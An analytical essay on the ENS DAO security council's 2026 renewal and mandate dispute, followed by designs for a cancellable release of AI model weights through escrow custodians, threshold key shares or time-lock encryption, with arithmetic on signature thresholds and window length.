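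The renewal passed a trial vote, in which Johnson abstained. He then voted against it in the binding vote, which ran from June 29 to July 6. ENS DAO's *[6.48][Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026) reports 1.14 million votes for and 3.86 million against. If Johnson cast all of his estimated 3.26 million votes, the other voters favored renewal by 1.14 million to about 0.6 million.

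While that vote was open, Wu proposed a successor council in *[Draft] [Social] Proposal for a New Security Council*. The draft required candidates to endorse a narrower mandate and barred anyone who had publicly contradicted it, which seems to have ruled out Millegan. Winners would have to sign an agreement with the ENS Foundation and pass identity and background checks. The DAO could remove members who acted outside the mandate.

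On the old council, Millegan, Karapetsas, Netto and Fire Eyes could together have vetoed the plan, but they would have been one signature short of the new threshold of five.

Wu justified the changes by arguing that a vague mandate might make a council hesitate during a real attack or turn it into a political veto over valid decisions. In *Discussion*, a thread about the draft, one delegate agreed that the mandate needed clarifying but wanted to renew the council first and reform it after the dispute. Otherwise, the delegate argued, the council would become a "permissioned check", approved by the voter it might have to restrain.

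Fourteen candidates stood. Under the rules set out by katherine.eth (2026), in *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, voters ranked the candidates, and each winner also had to beat an option called "none below". (katherine.eth is Wu's name on the forum.) Johnson, Van de Sande, Netto and Griff Green, the four members of the old council who stood, all won seats. The other winners were Hudson Jameson, Pablo Sabbatella, Colton Liberacki and Kevin Gaspar. Gaspar, in *[6.47] [Social] Proposal for a New Security Council*, disclosed that he had worked at ENS Labs for five years and was a director of the Foundation.

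Labs therefore had two people on the new council, apparently as many as on the old one, which included Johnson and Wu. The new council did have two critics of the treasury plan, Netto and Van de Sande, but Millegan, the only member who had promised to start a veto, no longer had a seat.

The new council still needed a binding vote to activate its power. Johnson put the proposal to a vote on the day he published it, because the old council's term was about to end. The Defiant quotes a delegate who would have liked at least 12 hours to read it first. The vote closed on July 20, and the grant of power then had to wait two days in the timelock. That left less than three days when both councils could cancel proposals.

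### An attack or a disputed policy?

ENS published the new mandate in full. A council member may vote to cancel a proposal only if it meets at least one of the conditions below. Nobody formally applied these conditions to the June version of the treasury plan, so the right-hand column is an assessment of how they would have applied if Johnson's votes had passed the plan.

| Condition for cancelling | Did the June plan meet it? |
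|---|---|
| (a) It violates a specific article of the constitution | Disputed |
| (b) It pays treasury assets to someone who gained the right to them by fraud, stolen credentials or a similar abuse | No |
| (c) It changes ENS's core programs after a vote won by bribery, vote buying or a flash loan, with published evidence | No |
| (d)(i) It passed only because of votes acquired by fraud, a flash loan, secret coordinated buying or other means closed to the public | Probably not, though the wording leaves room |
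| (d)(ii) It moves a significant part of the treasury to an account that is not accountable to the DAO, technically or legally | Probably not |

The argument over condition (a) concerned an article that lets the DAO spend surplus income on public goods "as ENS governance sees fit". One delegate argued that a Foundation board is not ENS governance, so the plan needed the higher majority required to amend the constitution. Labs considered the plan consistent with the article because token holders would be choosing to delegate the work to directors they could remove.

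Johnson voted with tokens he had received as a founder, a way of acquiring them that was not open to the public. Read literally, condition (d)(i) might therefore cover any close vote that a founder decides. Its drafters are very unlikely to have meant that, since Johnson had held the tokens openly for years and had announced that he would use them.

Condition (d)(ii) was a late addition. Under the first draft, the council could consider only how voters had obtained their votes. Van de Sande objected that a rich investor could buy tokens slowly and openly, break no rule, and then vote to take the treasury. Others replied that if the council could judge proposals by their effects, it could review any large reform and become a "shadow court". The final text allows the council to consider effects, but only when the money would go beyond the DAO's reach. Under the June plan, token holders kept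 a legal right to remove the directors, so the Foundation would probably have counted as accountable.

The plan's opponents had a better case under the old mandate, which covered voters with a financial reason to act against the DAO. Labs depended on the DAO for its budget, and its founder was about to cast the deciding votes on who would control the money. One delegate asked whether anyone would accept the same plan from BlackRock, the asset manager. A supporter replied that it matters who built the system and where their long-term interests lie. Members can reasonably consider that when they vote, but it is a poor rule for a cancel authority, which would have to judge people's characters.

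The plan looks more like a disputed policy than an attack. Named people proposed it openly, members debated it for weeks, and the money was still meant to serve ENS. At BonkDAO, by contrast, an anonymous account sent nearly the whole treasury to itself. But Labs had a serious conflict of interest, and Millegan had a reasonable argument for acting under the old mandate.

A mandate therefore has to define danger before a dispute begins, or each member will use their own definition, as Millegan did. For AI weights, the definition would have to concern the model's effects, because a fair vote gives a spending decision some legitimacy, but following the submission rules doesn't make a dangerous model any safer.

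### What happened in August

Wu published a revised plan over the summer. The DAO would keep a wallet holding about $16 million and all but 1 million of its 54.6 million ENS tokens, with that 1 million going to the Foundation's staff. The Foundation would take control of the Endowment, an investment fund of about $65 million. The Endowment's transactions would normally wait nine days in a separate timelock, and the security council could cancel them.

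In the discussion of katherine.eth (2026), *[Draft] [Executable] Next Era of ENS DAO*, critics said that Labs had made no serious concessions. In reply, Wu pointed to the tokens and the wallet. Most of the assets by total value stayed with the DAO. But the Foundation took control of about 80% of the assets other than ENS's own tokens, which Blockful also excluded when it estimated what an attacker could gain.

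The plan passed on August 8 by 1.27 million votes to 0.48 million, according to ENS DAO (2026). Johnson had assigned himself 3.26 million votes in June, far more than the winning side received, so he cannot have used them all. Without a breakdown of who voted for the plan, we cannot tell whether the result met Millegan's test of wide support.

The proposal entered the timelock on August 9 and was executed on August 11. The new council had two days to cancel it and did not. The Defiant's *ENS Tokenholders Hand Endowment Control to a Staffed Foundation* reported that Van de Sande, a council member, had voted against the plan. Opponents may have let it proceed because they respected the new mandate, or because they could not have gathered five signatures.

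Van de Sande objected to the code more than to the text. In a reply to the draft of *Next Era of ENS DAO*, he showed that the proposal removed the DAO from the chain of accounts that control the Endowment. Three of the Foundation's five key holders could then queue any transaction. The text limited the Foundation's start-up costs to $500,000, but no code enforced the limit. The text also omitted the address of the new timelock that would own the fund, so voters could find it only by decoding the proposal's instructions.

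The nine-day delay has exceptions too. The firm that manages the Endowment can keep trading without waiting, since a sale meant to limit losses in a falling market would be useless nine days later. According to the proposal, the Foundation may also receive approved budget payments without the delay.

### Control of the renewal

A security council exists partly to restrain whoever has the most votes, but at ENS a majority vote decides whether the council continues. Johnson could refuse to renew it until the terms changed, and then stand for a seat himself, without having to take control of the council or persuade its members. In 2024, the eight proposed members said they would abstain from the vote on their own appointment to stay impartial. The 2026 election rules did not call for candidates to abstain.

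The same problem could arise with AI weights, where a recipient or supplier with a vote on renewing the cancel authority could influence the veto without speaking to the people who held it. The recipient could block the renewal to be sure of getting the models. The supplier could withhold its vote until the authority went to members who would cancel whenever it asked.

The expiry date strengthened Johnson's position. With a month left, the old council could have delayed the treasury plan but not blocked it for good. Karapetsas conceded that a veto would last only until the council expired. Johnson's opponents also had to weigh their objections to his terms against the risk of a gap with no council to stop outside attackers. Johnson faced the same risk but had less to lose from a short gap, because it would also have removed the threat of a veto.

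ENS could have let the old council stay until a new one was ready. That would have removed the deadline, but members who expected to lose their seats would have gained from delay. Electing two members every six months might work better, since no single vote would decide the whole council. A voter with half the votes could still replace the whole council gradually, but others would have more time to respond.

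An expiry date makes most sense if the DAO uses the time to remove the original danger. Blockful had described the council as a way to gain time while participation in votes grew. By July 2026, one delegate estimated that the treasury held $130 million, protected by at most $20 million in tokens, slightly worse than Blockful's 2024 figures. The DAO has since begun paying people to take part. ENS DAO's newsletter of August 15, 2026 reports that the first round of payments distributed 5,000 ENS, worth roughly $20,000, among 734 accounts.

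The August plan also had a renewal problem, and a more serious one. The council's power to cancel the Endowment's transactions expires on August 7, 2028, while the Foundation's control of the fund has no expiry date. Only the Foundation can queue the action that would restore the council's power. In Van de Sande's words, "the watched party controls the renewal of its own watchdog". The council's power over the DAO's own proposals expires on July 16, 2028, and the independent directors' two-year terms end at about the same time.

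## How a cancellable release of model weights could be built

No published proposal seems to apply a cancellation window to the release of secret model weights, so the three builds compared here are assembled from known parts. The closest text from DeFi is a guide by the consultancy Chainscore Labs, *How to Architect a Timelock for AI Model Deployments*. Its design holds a new model version's fingerprint in an ordinary timelock for 3 to 14 days and includes a function to cancel the switch to that version. However, it assumes that reviewers can download the model during the delay, so there is no secret left to release. In AI governance, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt weights during training and an oversight body that grants the decryption key after assessing the risks. If that body does nothing, the weights stay locked, whereas under a cancellation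 window they would be released.

### Why a blockchain cannot hold the key

A timelock can pay a software team 50,000 tokens without keeping anything secret, because the tokens are entries in a public ledger and the program pays by changing those entries. Weights are useful to anyone who has a copy, so delivering them means revealing a secret. A smart contract on a public blockchain can't hold that secret, because anyone can read the data it stores. If the supplier put a decryption key in the contract, the key would be public on the day of the deposit.

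A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, but the supplier can encrypt this file once with a random 32-byte key and then guard only the key. Sui's *Security best practices and risk mitigations*, part of the documentation for a key service called Seal, recommends this method for large files. The blockchain then records a hash of the file as its fingerprint. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) points out that a fingerprint does not contain the record itself, so someone also has to store copies of the encrypted file.

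Ideally, the file would open by itself once the blockchain showed that the date had come and nobody had cancelled. Cryptographers call this extractable witness encryption, but *Storing and retrieving secrets on a blockchain* (2022) reported no known efficient way to build it. The paper instead divides the secret among a group of computers, which cooperate only when the blockchain shows that the condition has been met. So the blockchain can record the release date, the fingerprint and any cancellation, but people or machines outside it have to keep the key and act according to the record.

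### A custodian bound by a rule

In the simplest version, the supplier deposits the weights with a custodian. The supplier, recipient and custodian sign a contract that requires the custodian to deliver the weights on a set date unless the cancel authority sends a signed cancellation first. The custodian checks the signatures but does not judge the reasons for cancelling.

Software companies already use much of this arrangement. Escode's guide *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) describes an independent agent who stores a developer's source code for a client and releases it only after an event such as the developer's insolvency or a serious breach of contract. Escode sells this service and now markets it for AI weights. For a promised model, the agent would instead release the weights on a set date.

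Escrow contracts can contain something like a cancellation window. In a clause collected by Law Insider, a library of contracts, the escrow company Iron Mountain notifies the depositor when the client asks for the material. The depositor then has ten business days to state in writing that the condition for release has not occurred or no longer holds. An escrow for weights should give a separate cancel authority the right to object, because the depositor is the party most likely to want to back out.

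The custodian is supposed to deliver the model if the cancel authority is silent. If the custodian fails to act, the recipient gets nothing and has to go to court. *Delay and Escrow in the blockchain* (2023) lists other ways in which a single key holder can fail, such as releasing the secret early or telling it to friends. *CALYPSO* (Kokoris-Kogias, Alp and colleagues, 2021) adds that a dishonest custodian could do this without leaving any record. The custodian's government could also forbid the delivery, which is the danger the recipient wanted to escape. And if the custodian loses its only copy, the deposit is gone, but every backup gives thieves another target.

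One advantage of a custodian over the more elaborate designs is that it can delete the file after a cancellation, as long as the recipient has never received it, even in encrypted form. The supplier still has the model, but no more copies exist than before the deposit.

### Holders of key shares

The supplier can avoid relying on one custodian by splitting the key among several holders. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The supplier picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The holders receive the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the key at *x* = 0. One holder alone cannot recover the key, because lines through a single point can reach any height at *x* = 0.

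To require *t* holders instead of two, the supplier uses a curve that takes *t* points to determine. Real systems work with very large numbers and remainders after division, so that fewer than *t* shares give no information about the key. The holders can also generate the shares together, so nobody ever has the whole private key.

With 11 holders, of whom any six can decrypt, a release would go as follows:

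1. The holders create a public key and keep one share each of the matching private key.
2. The supplier encrypts the weights with a random file key, encrypts the file key with the holders' public key, and records the result on the blockchain together with the fingerprint.
3. A timelock queues an entry that authorizes the release. The cancel authority can delete this entry until someone executes it.
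4. When the delay ends, anyone can execute the entry, and the blockchain then shows the release as authorized.
5. Each holder's server sees the authorization, uses its share to compute a partial result, and encrypts this result so that only the recipient can read it.
6. The recipient combines six partial results to get the file key, decrypts the weights and checks the fingerprint.

Waiting for an authorization is safer than releasing at the set time unless a cancellation appears, because a server with an outdated copy of the blockchain would miss a cancellation made after its last update. A server that waits for an authorization does nothing if it loses touch with the network. The timelock also settles races between cancelling and executing, because the blockchain puts the two commands in order and every holder follows that order. An attacker could still feed a server false data, so Sui's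 *Seal Design* counts the blockchain computers that the key servers consult among the things that must be secure.

Most of these parts are already in use. Seal's key servers check a program on the Sui blockchain before they release a key. In the basic example, the program checks only that a set time has passed, but developers can write other conditions. *VetKeys* describes a system on another blockchain, the Internet Computer, where a quorum of the network's computers derives each key and a contract can withhold it until a set time or until a condition is met. Another explanation of that technology, *timelock encryption*, includes a dead man's switch, which decrypts and publishes a file unless its owner keeps sending a regular signal. The switch also releases by default, but its owner has to keep acting to prevent release, while a cancel authority would have to act only once.

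The model is released if the cancel authority does nothing. Up to five share holders can fail to respond without stopping the release, but if six do, the recipient gets nothing. Any six holders therefore have a hidden veto, like the multisig signers who carry out off-chain votes. This is less of a problem when the holders are automatic servers than when they are a committee that has to meet, although an operator can always switch a server off. If six shares were lost, the deposit would be permanently unreadable. A holder could also send a false result, but *Send Message to the Future?* (2024) describes a scheme, tested in several parts of the world, that lets anyone check what each holder reveals.

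Early collusion is the most serious weakness. Any six of the 11 holders with a copy of the encrypted file can open it before the date, or after a cancellation, possibly without anyone else finding out. Raising the threshold to nine means that nine holders have to collude, but losing three shares then makes the deposit permanently unreadable. Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues set *n* = 2*f* + 1 and *t* = *f* + 1, where *n* is the number of holders, *t* the number needed to decrypt and *f* the number who may fail or cheat. Six of 11 fits this rule with *f* = 5.

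They also suggest that holders put up collateral against bribes. If the secret is worth *v*, each holder locks *v*/*f*, so any six who collude stand to lose more than the secret is worth. If a model is worth the $1 billion it cost to train, each of the 11 holders would have to lock $200 million. Few organizations could do that, and a government might value the model at more than its training cost. Collateral also works only if someone can prove the misconduct. For weights, it probably matters more to choose holders in different countries who would lose a great deal of trust if caught.

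A thief might also steal shares one at a time. Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues recommend refreshing them regularly, for example every month. The holders compute new shares of the same private key and delete the old ones. Old shares can't be combined with new ones, so the thief would have to steal six within a month. In *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?*, Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues pass the secret between small committees whose members stay anonymous until they have handed it on and erased their shares. Their system is secure as long as an attacker controls less than 29% of all participants. But a country that has been promised a model will probably want to know who holds the key and where they live, which rules out anonymous holders.

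The supplier should use a separate key for each model. With Seal, one key opens everything that anyone encrypts to the same label, including later files, so a supplier who reused a label could give the recipient next year's model along with this year's. The release conditions should also be impossible to change. Sui warns that if the program containing them is upgradeable, its owner can change them at any time. Everyone could see the change, but the servers might already have released the keys by the time anyone noticed it.

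### Time-lock encryption and the two-part key

Time-lock encryption locks a file so that anyone can open it after a certain date but not before. Despite its name, it does not use a timelock, and it does not allow for a cancel authority.

The older method is a puzzle designed to take a computer a known amount of time to solve, but that estimate is unreliable. Ron Rivest published a puzzle in 1999 that was supposed to last 35 years. According to *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler), people solved it twice in 2019, once after three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor and once after two months on specialized hardware.

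The newer method, which Gailly and colleagues developed, relies on drand, a network run by a group of companies, universities and foundations. At the time of their paper, the network published a new number every 30 seconds, which nobody could predict unless enough members colluded. A sender can encrypt a file so that the number for a chosen future moment opens it. The network receives no information about the file. Even if its members agreed that a certain model was dangerous, they could stop the model's release only by withholding the number for that moment, which would also keep every other file encrypted for that moment locked.

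After the date, not even the sender can prevent decryption. Gailly and colleagues mention people who lock the key to their savings this way for their heirs. Someone who changes their mind can move the money before the date, so that the key opens an empty account. A supplier can't remove the weights from an encrypted file that someone else has. *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths* (2026) likewise lists time-lock puzzles as irrevocable once generated.

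The release of an ordinary file can be cancelled only until someone distributes the file. Unruh, in *Revocable Quantum Timed-Release Encryption*, compares time-lock encryption to a strongbox with a timer. A friend can return a strongbox unopened, but someone who returns a digital file may have copied it first, so Unruh calls revocation "trivially impossible classically". Unruh shows that revocation would be possible with quantum information, which in general cannot be copied, but storing quantum states for a long time was far beyond the technology of 2014.

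In the third build, the supplier encrypts the weights so that decrypting them requires both parts of a key. One part is under time-lock encryption and becomes public on the release date. The cancel authority holds the other part and publishes it if it has no objection. To cancel the release, the authority keeps its part secret or destroys it.

In this design, the weights stay locked if no one responds, so the release is no longer automatic and the recipient must again wait for a board's approval.

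Colluding to open the file early is harder than in the other builds, because the authority would need help from enough of drand's members. The network started its current service with 22 computers run by 18 organizations. Losses are a bigger danger. If the authority loses its part, nobody can ever open the file, unless it has divided that part among its members. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, the network's members would delete their keys if it shut down, so a file waiting for a later date would stay locked until quantum computers could break the encryption.

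| | Custodian | Key shares, 6 of 11 | Two-part key |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the cancel authority is silent | Release | Release | No release |
| Who can open the file early | The custodian alone | Any six holders | The authority together with enough of the time network |
| Loss that destroys the deposit | The custodian's copies | Six shares | The authority's part, or the time network |
| How to cancel | Send the custodian a signed order | Delete the entry in the timelock | Do nothing |

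The build with key shares fits the purpose best because it is the only one that releases the model by default without depending on one custodian. A supplier could add time-lock encryption as a second layer, so that six dishonest holders would have to wait until the release date to decrypt the model. After that date, the extra layer would give no protection, and keeping a cancelled model secret would depend on the holders alone.

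### Encrypted copies after a cancellation

The recipient may ask for the encrypted file on the day of the deposit, so that the supplier can't refuse to hand it over later. Getting the file early would save little time, because two terabytes take about four and a half hours to download at a gigabit per second. It would also mean that the recipient still had the file after a cancellation, and anyone who obtained six key shares could open it.

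The holders can erase their shares. At least six of the 11 have to do so, so that at most five shares remain. But they can't prove that they kept no copies, just as someone who returns a digital file can't.

A compromise is to keep the encrypted file at three storage sites in different countries, which deliver it only after the timelock has authorized the release. The recipient can get the file as long as one site is working. However, a single dishonest site could leak an encrypted copy, so the cancel authority should assume that copies exist and rely on the key shares to protect the weights.

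A quantum computer could also break the encryption, so drand's *security assessment of tlock* suggests counting on about five years of protection. Seal does not yet use quantum-resistant methods either. Five years may be enough for many models. If better algorithms keep halving the necessary computing power every eight months, training a comparable model five years later would take less than 1% of the original computing power, and others would probably have built one by then. Five years would not be enough for a model that is still dangerous after that.

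### A 90-day release

Suppose a supplier has promised a model to a partner country and uses 11 key holders and three storage sites. The 90 days are only an example, and the evidence on how long testing takes comes later.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −14 | The supplier deposits the weights and the software that runs them, and gives a testing lab access |
| −14 to 0 | The lab checks that the deposit is complete and is the promised model |
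| 0 | The lab confirms the fingerprint, anyone queues the release, and the 90 days begin |
| 1 to 60 | The lab tests the model, including versions retrained to remove its safeguards |
| 60 | The lab reports to the cancel authority |
| 61 to 85 | The authority questions the lab, hears the supplier and the recipient, and decides |
| 85 | The authority's own deadline for collecting signatures |
| 90, 12:00 UTC | The delay ends, and anyone can execute the release |
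| 90, soon afterwards | The recipient executes it, and the holders send their partial results |
| 104 | The grace period ends, and an unexecuted release lapses |

The delay should start only after the lab has checked the deposit. Otherwise, a supplier could deposit a damaged file and half the testing time could pass before anyone noticed. Software escrow has a similar step. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the escrow company NCC gives the owner 30 days to deposit the source code and then runs the tests the parties have agreed on. For weights, the lab would check that the file opens and runs, and that it performs as well as the model the supplier offers its customers.

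The blockchain has to store two fingerprints, one of the weights and one of the encrypted file. The lab decrypts the deposited file and checks that it contains the fingerprinted weights. Afterwards, anyone with access to a storage site can check that it still has the right encrypted file, without being able to decrypt it. The lab computes the fingerprint of the weights again before each series of tests, and the recipient does so after delivery, so both know that they have the same model. Because the lab needs access to the unencrypted weights, they could also leak from there.

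If the supplier finds a fault on day 70 and changes even one weight, the fingerprint changes. The corrected model then needs a new entry in the queue and another 90 days. This applies even to a small repair, because a fingerprint does not show how much has changed. The rules could allow a shorter test if the lab compares the two files and confirms that the change is minor.

The cancel authority has to treat noon on day 90 as final. The five days after the authority's own deadline are for problems such as a lost key or a signer who can't be reached.

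A cancellation must also take effect immediately, and only actions that start a release or change the rules should wait. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* describes a service that gives decryption keys only to programs on an approved list. It recommends a timelock of 24 to 72 hours for changes to the list, and even an emergency removal has to wait. If a cancellation had to wait two days, one that the authority signed on day 89 would take effect on day 91, after the release.

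### Postponing and cancelling

Suppose the lab reports a worrying result on day 80 but needs another month to confirm it. With the standard timelocks from Compound and OpenZeppelin, the authority would have to either cancel the release or let it go ahead without knowing whether the model is dangerous. After a cancellation, someone has to queue the release again and wait out the full delay. If only the supplier can queue it, the supplier can make a brief pause permanent by never doing so.

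The timelock should therefore have a separate function that postpones the release. For example, the authority could move the date by 30 days, at most twice, so the model would be released by day 150 unless the authority cancelled it. If the authority did nothing after the first postponement, the model would be released on day 120.

Software escrow has no such limit. In another clause collected by Law Insider, the escrow company DSI keeps the material after an objection until both parties agree, the dispute procedure ends or a court decides. An objection can therefore delay the release indefinitely. That may be tolerable for source code that a client needs only if its supplier goes bankrupt. But an AI model loses much of its value in two years, so a long enough delay has nearly the same effect as a cancellation.

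Permanently cancelling a release requires deleting its entry from the queue, deleting the file from the storage sites, and having the holders erase their shares. A wrongful cancellation then cannot be reversed unless the supplier deposits the model again. The holders could wait 30 days before erasing anything, to give the recipient time to appeal. The shares could be stolen during that extra month, but they have already been exposed to that risk for more than three months, so the wait is probably worth it.

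### How queued weights differ from a queued payment

Anyone with some technical skill can read a queued payment in the public log, although Optimism's *timelock guard* criticizes the most popular timelocks for storing only a hash themselves. For model weights, the public sees only a fingerprint. Even someone who has the file has to run the model to find out what it can do, because they can't tell by reading a trillion numbers.

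Outsiders can't raise an alarm about an encrypted model, which removes a defense that has helped several DAOs. The first public alarm at Drift came from outside the project, and an automatic alert about a public proposal saved hyUSD. With an encrypted model, the cancel authority depends almost entirely on the labs that have access. A second lab, chosen by someone else, would make it less likely that the danger is missed because one team is careless or compromised.

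The public queue can also help an attacker by showing when the release is due and perhaps who holds the key shares. It does not expose a payment in this way, because knowing about a transfer does not allow anyone to redirect it.

Unlike DeFi users, people whom a dangerous model might harm cannot withdraw during the delay, and most of them have no formal role in the agreement. The cancel authority has to act on their behalf, even though only the supplier and the recipient are likely to be directly involved.

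Finally, no one can patch released weights for everyone at once, the way Compound repaired its faulty upgrade in 2021. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also reports that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and that standard tests often fail to reveal this. A contract that forbids retraining or certain uses would be hard to enforce. Meta's license prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for that anyway.

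## How long a window and how many signatures

In the 90-day release described above, the cancel authority had five days to collect signatures, but the example did not specify how many it needed. That number and the length of the window both affect *m*, the chance of a missed cancellation, and *w*, the chance of a wrongful one. Nobody has measured either chance for AI models, but some arithmetic shows which choices matter most.

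### The signature threshold

Suppose a model in the queue is dangerous, and each of a council's eight members independently signs the cancellation in time with probability *s* = 0.8. The other 20% covers members who are traveling, have lost a key or don't find the evidence convincing. The chance that at least *k* of *n* members sign is

*P* = the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *s*ⁱ × (1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

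where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members from *n*. There are 56 ways to choose five members from eight, so the chance of exactly five signatures is 56 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2³, or 14.7%. Adding the chances of six, seven and eight signatures gives 94.4%.

The same formula covers wrongful cancellations. Suppose each member would join one with probability 0.2, perhaps under pressure from a government.

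| Signatures needed | A justified cancellation succeeds | A wrongful cancellation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 99.9% | 20.3% |
| 4 of 8 | 99.0% | 5.6% |
| 5 of 8 | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| 6 of 8 | 79.7% | 0.1% |

Going from four signatures to five, as ENS did in July 2026, raises the chance of a missed cancellation from 1.0% to 5.6% and lowers the chance of a wrongful one by the same amount. The better threshold therefore depends on how often dangerous and safe models come before the council and how much harm each error does. If the council sees nine safe models for every dangerous one, four signatures are better only if releasing a dangerous model is more than nine times as bad as withholding a safe one. Li and Hai (2026) prove a general version of this rule in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. The more harm accepting a bad proposal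 does, the more approvals a committee should require. For a cancel authority, this means requiring fewer signatures to cancel.

The result also depends heavily on how reliable the members are. If each signs a justified cancellation with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, a 4-of-8 council succeeds 83% of the time and a 5-of-8 council only 59%.

Owners of Bitcoin who divide control of their money among several keys have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of locking themselves out. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, let *x* be the share of keys needed. They assume that the owner can gather enough keys with probability 1 − *ax*²/2 and a thief with probability 1 − *bx*²/2, where *b* is larger than *a*. The threshold with the smallest expected loss is then

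*x* = √((*b* − *a*) / (*ab*)).

With the paper's example values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.5, *x* is about 0.77, or roughly six keys out of eight. The paper uses these curves for convenience, so the exact figure means little. The more useful result is that the best threshold rises when the keys are easier for the owner to reach or harder for thieves to steal. A cancel authority that gives its members backup keys and a telephone alarm can therefore require more signatures.

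Regular checks that council members can still use their keys would help too. The *Security Council Charter v0.1* of Optimism, a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, requires members to prove this periodically within a time limit. Anyone who fails automatically loses their seat. A council that might not cancel anything for years needs such a check, because otherwise it could discover lost keys only in an emergency.

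Postponing a release could take fewer people than cancelling it, as with Lido's sliding delay. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested something similar for councils that can override a network's software. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), he calculated that a 6-of-8 council has a 3.8% chance of being unable to act if each member has a 10% chance of failing. To answer the objection that six people may not sign fast enough, he proposed letting any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two while the others respond.

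For AI weights, two of the eight members might be enough to postpone a release by 30 days. With the probabilities used above, two members would almost always be available to do this when the danger was real, but two would also be willing about half the time when there was no danger. A low threshold is therefore tolerable only with a firm limit on the number of postponements, such as the limit of two suggested earlier.

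### When members fail together

The binomial formula assumes that members fail independently. Buterin warns that this is unrealistic, because members can collude, or someone can coerce or hack them all in the same way.

Even a small shared risk can affect the miss rate more than the choice of threshold does. Suppose that in one case out of ten, all eight members fail to sign for the same reason, such as a test report that wrongly clears the model. In the other nine cases, each member signs independently with probability 8/9, so each still signs 80% of the time overall. A 4-of-8 council then misses 10.1% of dangerous models and a 5-of-8 council misses 10.7%, compared with 1.0% and 5.6% when members were fully independent. Adding more members would not bring either figure below 10%.

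Members may share a source of information without realizing that it is a weakness. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required at least three people to approve transfers from its main reserve. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* how, in February 2025, attackers altered what the signers saw when they approved a transaction and took more than $1.4 billion. The additional signers gave little protection because they all saw the same false information. If a cancel authority relies on one report from one lab, a false all-clear could likewise persuade every member not to sign a cancellation.

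Using AI models as extra reviewers would only partly solve this. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. Among openly released models from different families, the average correlation between errors was about 0.6, where 1 means that the models share the same underlying error. Asking one model the same question several times usually gave almost perfectly correlated errors.

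Li and Hai also derive how much a large committee can achieve when its members make correlated errors. If each member is right with probability *c* and the correlation is *ρ*, the error rate of a majority vote falls no lower than

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*c*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With *c* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.6, this is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single member. Human experts may be less alike than language models, but nobody seems to have measured this for councils of the kind considered here.

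A shared employer can have a similar effect. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) catalogues 72 attacks on bridges between blockchains. In 11 of them, which cost about $1.1 billion in total, attackers obtained enough signers' keys to approve a payment. At one bridge, Multichain, a single party controlled the whole signing system. For this reason, L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a standard for rating networks built on Ethereum, counts several keys held by the same organization as one.

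Suppose three of the eight council members work for an AI model's supplier, and the supplier tells them not to sign a cancellation. If each of the other five has an 80% chance of signing, a 5-of-8 council, which needs all five, has a 33% chance of cancelling. A 4-of-8 council needs only four of them and has a 74% chance. If the supplier instead wanted to break its promise by cancelling the release, its three employees would need two outsiders to sign on a 5-of-8 council, but only one on a 4-of-8 council.

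Optimism's charter allows at most one member from any organization and requires the number of members living in any one country to be smaller than the number of signatures needed to act. The country rule prevents a government from forcing the council to act, but not from blocking it. On a 5-of-8 council, the rule allows four members from one country, and those four could block every cancellation by refusing to sign. A *k*-of-*n* cancel authority has to guard against both dangers, so each country should have no more than *k* − 1 members and no more than *n* − *k*. For both 4-of-8 and 5-of-8, that means at most three. Even three may be too many if several members live in countries whose governments usually act together.

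A second council doesn't help if it has the same members as the first. Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, had two multisigs. One could make changes after a delay if seven of its twelve members signed. The other had a higher threshold and was supposed to stop malicious changes. A post on Goverland, a service for following DAO votes, pointed out that both had the same twelve members. If seven of them agreed on a malicious change, the remaining five were too few to stop it. An appeal body for cancelled AI releases would likewise need members who did not take part in the original decision.

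### What has to fit inside the window

The window has to be long enough for someone to find the danger, for the cancel authority to decide what to do, and for enough members to sign. A cancellation that comes after the window closes has no effect, even if each step was quick.

Releasing weights leaves less room for error than an ordinary emergency in DeFi. Ahmadvand and colleagues describe a bridge that lets $1 million leave at once and another $1 million per day. If the operators stop an attack after an hour, the loss is only about $1.04 million, no matter how much the bridge holds. No such limit is possible for weights, because the loss is total once someone has a complete copy.

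L2BEAT sets the length of a window by adding up the time needed for each task. Optimistic rollups are networks that report their results to Ethereum, which accepts them unless someone proves an error during a challenge period. According to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update*, this period was traditionally seven days. Six were for detecting an attack by a majority of the computers that run Ethereum and organizing a new version without the attackers, and one was for submitting the proof. For networks at its middle rating, L2BEAT decided not to require protection against such an extreme attack and lowered the minimum to five days. Four of these are for recovering from network failures, which is eight times the 12-hour upper limit that Buterin had suggested from past experience.

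By contrast, Ahmadvand and colleagues give their best score to bridges that wait 48 hours before an upgrade, but acknowledge that the cutoff is their own judgment.

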